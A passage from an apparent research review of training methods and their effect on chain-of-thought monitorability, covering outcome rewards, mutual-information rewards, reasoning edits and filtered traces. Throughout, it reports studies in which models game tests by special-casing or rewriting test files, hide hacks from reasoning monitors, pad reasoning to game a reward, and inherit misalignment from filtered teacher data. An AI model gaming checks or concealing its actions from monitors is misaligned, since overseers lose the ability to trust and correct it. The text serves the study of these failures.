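Spillover also suggests that the DeepMind framework should include implicit rewards on reasoning. The average penalty that follows a piece of reasoning acts like a reward on that reasoning, even if the developer never specified one. In the terminal and hint tasks, this implicit reward conflicts with the task reward, so the amended framework would predict the loss of monitorability.

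### Outcome training without a penalty

Outcome training doesn't always make reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They added hints to test questions and had a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of affected answers the monitor flags by the share of unaffected answers it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all answers at random scores 0.25.

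| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figure is the highest point in the first 300 steps, and the later one is the gain over that peak. A score that only fluctuated at random would also show an early gain followed by little change, so the smaller gains may not be real. The evidence that instruction-following data helps is more convincing. When Xiong and colleagues added a stage of training on this data after the other domains, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

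Better performance did not reliably improve monitorability. Training on mathematics problems that the model usually failed led to an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for problems it usually solved. Raising the limit on response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the average, from 0.36 to 0.29.

The gains may not mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Monitorability rose as the models' outputs became less varied and as both reasoning and answers attended more to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning usually fell. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention them more often even if its reasoning reveals no more about anything else. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They also changed the conclusions of reasoning traces to see whether the answers changed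 to match. Those results agreed well with the hint scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

### When the outcome reward itself is wrong

Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) instead rewarded outputs that went against the task, without rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. One reward required responses to exceed the word limit in the prompt. Another favoured responses by Google's Gemini models over equally good ones by Anthropic's Claude. The third was given for code that passed only some of its tests.

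On average, the three trained models hacked in 87% of rollouts, and a monitor that read only the prompt and reasoning flagged 18% of the hacks. The models often reasoned about how to do the task as stated before hacking it. For example, they reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote far more than it allowed. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

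These hacks are hard for this kind of monitor to catch because they are easy to perform without planning. A word counter would catch every overlong response, but developers want to read the reasoning partly to find hacks they haven't anticipated, and the reasoning would have been little help here. Contradicting the prompt was not the whole cause, since the scores improved for one model but fell for the other two when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt.

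Their remedy is to describe the reward to the model. They save rollouts and rewards from a first training run and have another model propose descriptions of what the reward favors. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward. In a second run, they add it to the prompt for half of the rollouts, then update the model as if the description were absent. The model learns to mention the real objective on its own, with reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

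The method increased the share of hacks the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so developers still have to fix the reward. The method also caused false alarms for models trained on correct rewards, especially in the task of comparing responses.

### Paying for disclosure

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards honest reasoning directly. Its prompts contain an intervention meant to push the model towards a particular outcome. One judge checks whether the answer matches that outcome, and another checks whether the reasoning openly cites the intervention as a reason for the answer.

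| Answer | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

The reward encourages a model to follow the intervention as well as to disclose it. A model that follows the intervention and says so receives a reward of 4, while one that ignores it receives 0. If a model discloses with probability *d* when it follows the intervention, its average reward for following is 6*d* − 2, which is above 0 whenever *d* is above one third. Unless something else in training counteracts this, the model could become both more open and easier to mislead.

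Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, avoid choosing what the model should disclose. They reward reasoning that helps predict the answer. For rollout *i* in a group of *K*, the estimate is

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_k)$$

The reward is based on how much more likely the answer is after its own reasoning than after the group's reasoning on average. The trainer divides this by the answer's length and caps the reward. Over many rollouts, this estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

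Suppose a flawed mathematics checker accepts either the correct answer or any negative number. In one rollout the model reasons honestly and answers 30, and in another it plans to exploit the checker and answers −1. If each answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other's, both rollouts score log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces look honest and each leads to −1 half the time, the score is zero. The score is also close to zero if every rollout reliably answers 30, however clear the reasoning is, so the reward has little effect on problems where the answers don't vary.

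The researchers tested this on coding, on mathematics with a checker like the one above, and on translating theorems into the formal language Lean 4. Every environment had a flaw that the model could exploit. Outcome rewards alone lowered the monitor's accuracy in mathematics and Lean 4, and a reward for avoiding detection lowered it further in all three environments. Adding the mutual-information reward kept accuracy high even when the model was rewarded for avoiding detection. Hacking disappeared in coding, never developed in mathematics and became less common in Lean 4. The mutual-information estimate tracked monitor accuracy poorly in Lean 4.

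A judge also rated how completely the final models' reasoning explained their answers, from 0 to 4:

| Rewards in training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and avoiding the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Penalising reasoning that the monitor flagged raised the judge's ratings in coding and mathematics but made hacking harder to detect. Reasoning can therefore look more complete to a judge while becoming less useful for monitoring, so the monitor's accuracy is better evidence than the judge's ratings.

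A model could game the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. The researchers tested this by telling a larger model that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of traces. The researchers conclude that current models don't meaningfully game the reward, but the copying suggests that models may behave differently when they know about it.

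In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used the mutual-information reward to repair a model that had already learned to hide its hacks. They concentrated on the least informative reasoning and limited how far the model's answers could change given the same reasoning. As in reward targeting, they separated the updates, so the reward changed only the reasoning tokens and the limit changed only the answer tokens.

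| Coding model | Hacks, % of rollouts | Hacks the monitor caught, % | False alarms, % | Correct solutions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 11.2 |
| Mutual information only | 10.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Mutual information and the limit | 26.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 48.6 |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all rollouts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less hacking, because the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks. The researchers distinguish revelation, where the model behaves the same way but its reasoning now shows it, from replacement, where the model behaves differently.

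Training can make a monitor look better than it is by removing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. An earlier version of the information-theory paper describes a customer-service model that concealed a product defect in 76% of its responses. After training with the mutual-information reward, the model disclosed the defect every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. With no deception left to detect, a monitor that labelled every response honest would also have scored 100%.

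## Training experiments that correct, rewrite or shorten reasoning first

A penalty discourages a piece of reasoning but doesn't show the model a better one. Trainers can do that by editing the reasoning and training the model on the result, as Dietz proposed to do with bridging sentences. Researchers have tried correcting the first mistake in a failed attempt (Intervention Training), tidying the reasoning on problems the model already solves (self-rewriting), and ending the reasoning soon after the right answer appears (Dynamic Rollout Editing).

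### Correcting the first wrong step

When every rollout on a hard problem fails, VPPO can still credit the correct part of an attempt, but the model has to find the right next step by itself. In *InT*, a paper from January 2026, the model writes that step with the help of a reference solution:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model receives the reference solution and checks its attempt against it, step by step.
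3. It identifies the first critical error, meaning a factual mistake or a fallacy that derails the argument and that the attempt never corrects.
4. It writes a replacement step, called the intervention, as though it were still solving the problem. The intervention can sketch the way forward but must not state the answer.
5. The trainer samples 32 continuations from the intervention and keeps the example only if at least one reaches the right answer.
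6. The model is ready for ordinary reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on these examples.

For the rollout that ended at 42 in the pen problem, the fine-tuning would cover these tokens:

| Text | Trained on? |
|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | Yes |
| Pencils are usually cheaper than pens | Yes |
| 36 + 6 = 42 (the mistake) | No |
| "The shop takes 6 dollars off, so I should subtract" (the intervention) | Yes |
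| 36 − 6 = 30 (the continuation) | No |

If the mistake is at step *t*\*, the fine-tuning therefore maximizes

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_{t^*-1}\mid x)+\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_{t^*}\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t^*-1})$$

where *x* is the problem, the *y* terms are the original steps and *ỹ* is the intervention. One equation in the paper also includes the mistaken step, but the text and the algorithm leave it out. The pencil remark stays in because Intervention Training looks for mistakes, not padding.

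The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and about 4,500 hard problems, and 1,076 interventions passed the filter. They first tested whether interventions helped on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times:

| Starting point for new continuations | Problems solved, of 334 | Successful continuations, % |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.10 |
| Just before the mistake | 31 | 0.07 |
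| Just after the mistake | 29 | 0.07 |
| After the intervention | 80 | 1.56 |
| After an intervention written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17 |
| After an intervention by a 30-billion-parameter model | 101 | 2.87 |

The paper reports a 22-fold rise in the success rate, but its smallest percentages don't fit the stated 32 continuations per problem. At 32 per problem, there would be 10,688 continuations in total, and 0.07% of them is about 8, too few to solve 29 problems. The figures would fit 128 continuations per problem. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

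Finding the mistake was not enough here, since restarting just before the mistake worked no better than starting over. But in an earlier experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the editor, restarting there raised the number of solved problems from 98 to 120 out of 235, and adding the intervention raised it to 145.

The researchers also compared ways of fine-tuning on the interventions:

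| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved, of 235 | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the mistake, and the intervention | 202 | 7.7 |
| The same, without filtering out failed interventions | 196 | 5.1 |
| Intervention only | 162 | 2.9 |
| Steps before the mistake, intervention and continuation | 111 | 2.3 |

Training on the steps before an intervention probably helped because the intervention is useful only after those steps. Training on the continuation did harm, which is more surprising because the model wrote it without seeing the reference solution. The researchers think that copying complete solutions narrows what the model explores during later reinforcement learning.

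Every method in the final comparison received 400 steps of reinforcement learning. For AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
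| Imitate reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Imitate fully rewritten attempts, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Intervention Training, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

In the paper's main result, Intervention Training combined with reinforcement learning raised the score on IMO-AnswerBench by nearly 14 points, but reinforcement learning alone raised it by almost 12. The test had only 40 problems, so the difference of roughly 2 points amounts to less than one problem. The training pool also contained other problems from the same benchmark. Across the four benchmarks, adding Intervention Training to reinforcement learning raised the average score by 3 points. The paper reports a lead of 5.5 points because its average includes the reward on the training problems.

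A short correction worked much better than a complete solution. Imitating the reference solutions made the model worse than it was before training, and having it rewrite its whole failed attempt led to lower scores than reinforcement learning alone.

### Rewriting reasoning that already works

*Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) edits successful attempts. The model first makes four attempts at a problem. If any are wrong, it makes four more and GRPO continues as usual. If all four are right, the model rewrites each reasoning trace and answers the question again from the rewritten version.

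The rewriting prompt contains only the old reasoning, without the question. The model's task is to make the reasoning more organized, coherent and accurate while keeping the main ideas and still sounding like thinking aloud. The model may drop reflective sentences that add no significant new ideas, but the prompt has no instruction to shorten the text.

If all eight answers are right, the rewrites get a reward of 1 and the originals get 0. That gives advantages of +1 and −1, which the trainer divides by 5. If a rewrite leads to a wrong answer, the ordinary rewards for correctness apply instead. With self-rewriting, unlike with GRPO, the model can therefore learn from problems it always solves.

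Suppose the rewrite of a pen solution drops the remark about pencils. Both versions start with the multiplication, so its −0.2 in the original and +0.2 in the rewrite roughly cancel. After the multiplication, the remark gets −0.2 and going straight to the subtraction gets +0.2. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning can therefore focus the update on the edit, even when every step in a version gets the same credit.

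The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. They used DeepSeek-V3 to check the reasoning for four flaws: too much thought on easy points, too little on hard ones, repetition and disorder.

| Model and training | Accuracy, % | Tokens | Judged quality, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none | 66.9 | 4,355 | 65.4 |
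| 1.7B, GRPO | 66.9 | 3,869 | 66.4 |
| 1.7B, self-rewriting | 66.2 | 2,835 | 73.5 |
| 4B, none | 76.1 | 4,025 | 67.1 |
| 4B, GRPO | 75.8 | 3,681 | 68.6 |
| 4B, self-rewriting | 76.5 | 2,217 | 77.4 |
| 8B, none | 78.2 | 4,243 | 72.1 |
| 8B, GRPO | 78.2 | 3,887 | 72.0 |
| 8B, self-rewriting | 78.8 | 2,293 | 79.3 |

Self-rewriting made the reasoning 35% to 46% shorter and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction. It added about 10% to training time. The shorter style also spread to problems the model often failed. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model's responses fell from 8,063 tokens to 4,018, while its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.1%.

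The evidence for rewriting only the easy problems is weaker. Accuracy was 78.8% when the researchers rewrote only those, 77.9% when they rewrote a random half of the samples, and 77.8% when they rewrote all of them.

The higher quality scores partly reflect length, since several of the judged flaws involve writing too much. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, because another method shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's responses to almost the same length, 2,204 tokens, and their judged quality was 73.6 instead of 77.4. GPT-4o and a third judge also preferred the rewritten style. All of these judges saw only the reasoning text, so they could assess how well it read but not whether it described how the model reached its answer.

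### Stopping after the answer appears

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, cut only the end of the reasoning. A program reads each trace sentence by sentence until it can extract the correct answer, but that sentence may be part of an unfinished calculation. The trainer therefore adds a "Final Answer" heading after the sentence and lets the model continue. If the model doesn't give the same answer and close its reasoning, the trainer repeats the test at later sentences until it does. The model then writes a new solution for the user, and the trainer keeps the edit only if that solution is correct.

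Suppose the model solves the pen problem and then adds a check:

1. 12 × 3 = 36.
2. 36 − 6 = 30.
3. Let me check: 30 + 6 = 36, and 36 ÷ 3 = 12.

The edit keeps the first two lines and ends the reasoning there. Each group contains four original rollouts and a counterpart for each. The counterpart is the edited version, or a copy of the original if the edit failed. Accepted edits score 1, other correct rollouts score 0, and wrong rollouts score −1.

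If all four originals are correct and all the edits succeed, the edits have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. To avoid penalizing the useful calculations, the trainer masks the shared beginning in the original:

| Text | Credit in the original | Credit in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The two calculations | 0 | +1 |
| The check | −1 | absent |
| The new ending | absent | +1 |

Without the mask, the model shortened its reasoning before the answer the most, and accuracy later fell. Accuracy also fell when the trainer cut the reasoning where the answer first appeared, without testing whether the model could finish from there. In that case, the solutions written for the user became longer, which suggests that unfinished reasoning had moved into them.

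### Thinking before and after the answer

Wei and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO encourages this extra reasoning. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome and format rewards, words associated with checking became more common before and after the answer first appeared. On the same problems, successful rollouts also repeated their answers slightly more often than failed ones, so uniform credit would reinforce the repetition.

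For example, the model had to give the length of a walk in minutes. Early in training, it found 3 hours and 24 minutes but wrote 344 as its answer. Later, it converted the hours to minutes and correctly wrote 204. Later still, it wrote 204, checked every equation again and repeated 204, which only made the response longer.

The comparison between successful and failed rollouts doesn't fully establish the cause. A failed attempt may reach its answer later and have less room to repeat it, so the repetition may only reflect how easily the model solved the problem. Training would still reinforce the repetition because the update depends on its correlation with success.

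The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics, science and code:

| Model | Original | GRPO | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, accuracy | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| 4B, thinking tokens | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 |
| 8B, accuracy | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| 8B, thinking tokens | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 |
| 30B, accuracy | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
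| 30B, thinking tokens | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 |

Editing shortened the reasoning by 22% to 28%, and only the largest model became less accurate than before training. The comparison with other methods favors editing on length because of how the researchers chose checkpoints. For editing, they used the first checkpoint whose average reasoning was shorter than the original model's reasoning up to the point where it reached its answer. They ran the other methods to step 100, or until just before training collapsed.

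On selected AIME24 problems, Wei and colleagues found that most of the reduction in length came after the answer. Some must also have come before it, at least on the validation problems, if the selected model's complete reasoning there was shorter than the original model's reasoning up to the answer. In the paper's example, about a lottery, the text after the answer shrank from roughly 12,200 characters in the original model to 32 in the trained model, and the text before it shrank from about 10,600 to 7,200.

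### What each edit teaches

| | Intervention Training | Self-rewriting | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lesson | A better next step | A tidier style | An earlier stop |
| Typical starting text | Failed attempts on hard problems | Correct attempts on easy problems | Attempts in which the right answer appears |
| Test for unlikely text | Average over the whole trace | None | One example |
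| Test for use of hindsight | Corrections with and without a reference solution | None | None |
| Test of whether the trained model's reasoning explains its answers | None | None | None |

Only Intervention Training adds a mathematical idea that the model failed to use by itself. The other two edits mostly select from reasoning that already works, which may be why they affect length much more than accuracy.

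### Text the model would rarely have written

An edit may contain words to which the model gave a low probability. Learning them requires a large change to the model, which can disturb other abilities. *InT* compared the average likelihood of different training texts under the original model. Traces with interventions were the most likely, followed by complete rewrites, then text from DeepSeek-R1 and the reference solutions. Training on unlikely text made the model's next-token predictions more random, while Intervention Training left them about as random as before.

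We can learn little about the interventions from that average, because they were usually under 200 tokens long, while full rollouts averaged nearly 7,000. In most traces, the model's own earlier steps would largely determine the result. The finding supports keeping edits short but doesn't show that the model would readily write the new step.

Dynamic Rollout Editing has the opposite problem, because GRPO's usual limits can stop the model from learning unlikely text. With the limit used in the comparison runs, a favored token that started at a probability of 0.01 would stop being reinforced at 0.0128 until the next batch. Wei and colleagues changed the update to keep reinforcing favored tokens beyond the limit. Reasoning shortened more slowly with the ordinary limit. The paper illustrates the low probabilities with one pair of traces, which can't show how common the problem is.

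Yao and colleagues report no such measurement. The model wrote every rewrite itself, but it did so while reading a finished trace, so it might rarely write the same text when given only the question.

### Corrections written with hindsight

A mathematically sound correction can still teach the wrong lesson if only someone who knows the answer would have thought of it. Intervention Training tries to prevent this by discarding interventions that contain the final answer, but an example in the paper suggests that this filter is too narrow. The problem asks for the smallest number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in a sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern, and the answer is 2,026. The intervention describes a sequence with exactly *k* + 1 different blocks of length *k*. It passes the model's own check because it never states 2,026, but a reader can get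 the answer by adding 1 to 2,025.

The success of the corrections depended partly on outside knowledge. Interventions written without reference solutions led to correct answers on 47 of the 334 problems, compared with 80 for those written with them. The method is meant to teach the model something new, but the model may learn to state a useful fact without learning how to find it. To test for memorization, the researchers compared traces on two unseen olympiad problems. On one, the trained model found that a small case contradicted its formula and corrected the formula. This is encouraging, but two problems are too few to rule out memorization.

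In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of hindsight more directly. They had a 7-billion-parameter distilled model solve 100 problems with different amounts of help, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Help in the prompt | Correct, % | Tokens | Uncertainty words |
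|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter text contains fewer of these words, but their rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written either without help or with the full solution provided. Both kinds lowered accuracy, but the guided responses lowered it much more. Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided responses and to 20.2% with the guided ones. On MATH-500, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively.

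Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the missing expressions of uncertainty, which they think help a model notice and correct its mistakes. But the guided responses were also about six times shorter, so this comparison can't show whether the damage came from the missing uncertainty or the shorter length. In another experiment, the model wrote its own responses, and a copy of the model that could see the solution supplied the training signal for each token. AIME24 accuracy still fell by about 40%, so hindsight can cause harm even when a model trains on its own text.

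*InT*'s short corrections limit this risk because they leave most of each trace as the model wrote it. Self-rewriting is riskier, since the rewriter sees how the reasoning ended and could drop the failed attempt at 7 in the search for a factor of 221. Working only on easy problems probably helps, because the model rarely needs luck to solve them.

Dynamic Rollout Editing decides when to stop by using the correct answer, which the trained model won't have. In the earlier example, where a check fixes the 10% of first results that are wrong, the edits would remove the check after a correct first result and keep it after a wrong one. If correct and wrong results look equally convincing, the model can't learn to tell them apart and may check less often after both. A rollout that stops at a wrong answer gets a reward of −1, which discourages dropping checks. The nearly unchanged benchmark scores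 suggest that most of the lost checks were unnecessary on those tests, but Wei and colleagues recommend separate testing wherever extra verification matters.

Some methods also tell the model to hide that it has seen the solution. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), the model sees a reference solution but has to derive every result from scratch and write as if solving the problem for the first time, without mentioning the reference. Training also pushes the model away from text written by a copy of itself that is given known values and tends to jump to conclusions that fit them. This may produce better derivations, but the training text still misrepresents where the ideas came from.

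### Whether the edited reasoning still explains the answer

Self-rewriting tests whether the model answers correctly after reading the rewritten reasoning, but only on problems it had just solved in all four attempts, so many rewrites would pass even if the model ignored them. Dynamic Rollout Editing shows that the model can answer after the shortened reasoning, but not that it needed that reasoning.

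Intervention Training has better evidence that the correction plays a causal role before training, because changing one step changed how often the original model succeeded. Testing whether the trained model still depends on such steps would require removing or resampling them in its new traces.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study of length pressure shows why this further test matters. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes mainly from patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a length target, its reasoning still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The share of answers that matched its most common answer across repeated attempts fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score, NSG, fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The study did not train on edited traces, but a model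 trained on rewrites could change in the same way, and a judge who read only its explanation could miss the change.

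## Training experiments that filter or paraphrase reasoning first

A trainer can also choose which reasoning traces to train on, or reword them without changing their meaning. Choosing traces is probably routine. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies that keep the reasoning from successful attempts and mix it into the training data of later models. Any tendency that remains in the selected reasoning could then pass to those models.

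### Honest solutions from a prompt that encouraged hacking

Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model only on honest solutions and found that it cheated more often. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by writing a special case for that input. The researchers counted any such special case as a hack.

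1. They added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests, with special cases if necessary, or go unrewarded. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed the remaining hacks with a judge and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and code.
4. They measured hacking on new problems of the same kind.

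In a comparison run, which they called standard training, they kept the system prompt in the training examples. Standard training made GPT-4o-mini hack less, while training without the prompt made it hack significantly more than before. The researchers then trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions:

| Model | Hacking after training without the prompt | Compared with standard training |
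|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose, with the largest effect | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that training on honest solutions without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. The comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, standard training on hacks keeps the instruction to hack, so the model may learn to hack only when told to.

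The filter checked only the code, and the remaining reasoning often discussed tests. A judge found that 50% of the honest traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one trace, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a conditional to get around the test, then wrote the correct function. In another, it planned to return the wrong maximum in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but its code returned the correct maximum.

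### Why honest solutions increased hacking

The researchers' main explanation is that fine-tuning reinforced the line of thought along with the code. Suppose a model thinks about satisfying the tests in 10% of attempts and hacks in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. If training raises the share of attempts with such thoughts to 32% and lowers the chance of acting on them to 30%, the model hacks 9.6% of the time. If another model starts with such thoughts in 90% of attempts and acts on 80% of them, training it to the same levels lowers its hacking rate from 72% to 9.6%. This would explain why hacking rose in some models and fell in others. One commenter similarly suggested that the models learned little new from the honest answers but a lot from the reasoning.

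Another possibility is subliminal learning, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes as a student model inheriting a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to the trait. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they did when GPT-4o-mini learned from its own solutions. A signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation, because removing the prompt also increased hacking in the other three models relative to standard training. Such a signal could still explain why GPT-4o-mini changed most, and a commenter noted that subliminal learning might cross between base models for some traits.

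A third explanation is that the filter favors problems that are hard to hack. On such problems, talking about a hack without carrying it out may be the most hack-like thing a model can do, so removing the easily hacked problems would leave mostly this behavior. The researchers replied that sampling ten solutions reduces the bias. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten samples include at least one honest solution in 65% of cases, compared with 10% for a single sample. The cross-model test can't exclude this explanation, because every model received the same selected data. But standard training used that data too, so the choice of problems alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

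Commenters asked for three further experiments that would help separate these explanations:

| Experiment | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Train on the code without the reasoning | Whether the code alone carries the tendency |
| Reword or rewrite the reasoning | Whether the tendency depends on wording or on the talk about tests |
| Mask the reasoning tokens | Whether the model has to be trained to write the reasoning, or only to continue from it |

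The researchers agreed that it would be valuable to train on answers alone and on rewritten reasoning. They also considered selecting traces that don't mention tests, and predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. The later experiments below test related questions on different data, but don't include any of these three experiments.

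The result comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this procedure is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking might make it hack more, no matter how accurately the reward detects hacks.

### When removing the hacks was enough

A better outcome filter prevented hacking in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the expression into a program, but it can also edit the file that tests the program. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions with summarized reasoning from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks that passed because o4-mini had rewritten the test.

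They fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then trained them with GRPO, rewarding passed tests. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its attempts, although Llama3.1-8B still hardly hacked. When they removed every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of problems without hacking, the best result of any remedy they tried.

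The two studies probably differ because their honest solutions came from different sources. Nobody told o4-mini to hack, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. Most of its honest traces would therefore have had little to do with hacking. Azarbal and colleagues generated every trace by instructing the model to pass the tests by any means, and their filter removed the hacks but not the instruction's influence on the remaining traces.

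### What a content filter can miss

A trainer who filters the reasoning as well as the answer could still miss some hacks, because they leave no obvious sign in the reasoning. In the coding experiments from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted hacked code after reasoning that omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate.

Suppose 100 traces contain 20 hacks that the reasoning mentions, 5 hacks that it doesn't mention, and 75 honest solutions. A filter that reads only the reasoning removes the first 20. The share of hacks falls from 25% to about 6%, but all the remaining examples of hacking teach the model to hack without mentioning it. Since 1.2% was enough to cause trouble in *Countdown-Code*, 6% is not a safe amount.

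Even a perfect reader of both reasoning and answers might not be enough. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teacher models to give bad advice or make similar mistakes in one subject, then used them to train well-behaved copies of the original model on harmless prompts. A judge removed any misaligned answers from the teachers' text, with a stricter standard than the researchers used in testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions and the original model to 6.7%. Their students scored as follows:

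| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after training on varied prompts, % | After training on mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching all of the teacher's next-token probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2 | 24.5 |

In a variant of the last method, the researchers also filtered the student's own answers before each update. They discarded 15–20% of the samples, but the student became just as misaligned as it did without the filter.

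Some of the transfer on varied prompts could come from subtly bad answers that the judge missed. This is less likely in mathematics, where transfer was much weaker but still well above the original rate. The students and teachers came from the same model, as is usual when a developer trains a model on its own selected traces. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's filtered chains of thought. They found that an aligned teacher could reverse the misalignment with almost any data, and conclude that safe training of this kind depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the data's content.

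| Training example | Filter on the answer | Filter on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code after planning a hack | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Hacked code after innocent reasoning | Removes it, if the check detects the hack | Keeps it |
| Innocent text from a misaligned teacher | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Removing every trace in which the model considers a hack could also remove useful examples. In some of those traces, the model explicitly rejects the hack, and training on them might teach it to do the same. A commenter on the perfect-labels experiment suggested training on these traces separately to find out whether the rejection influences the model more than the planning does.

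### Paraphrasing to remove hidden information

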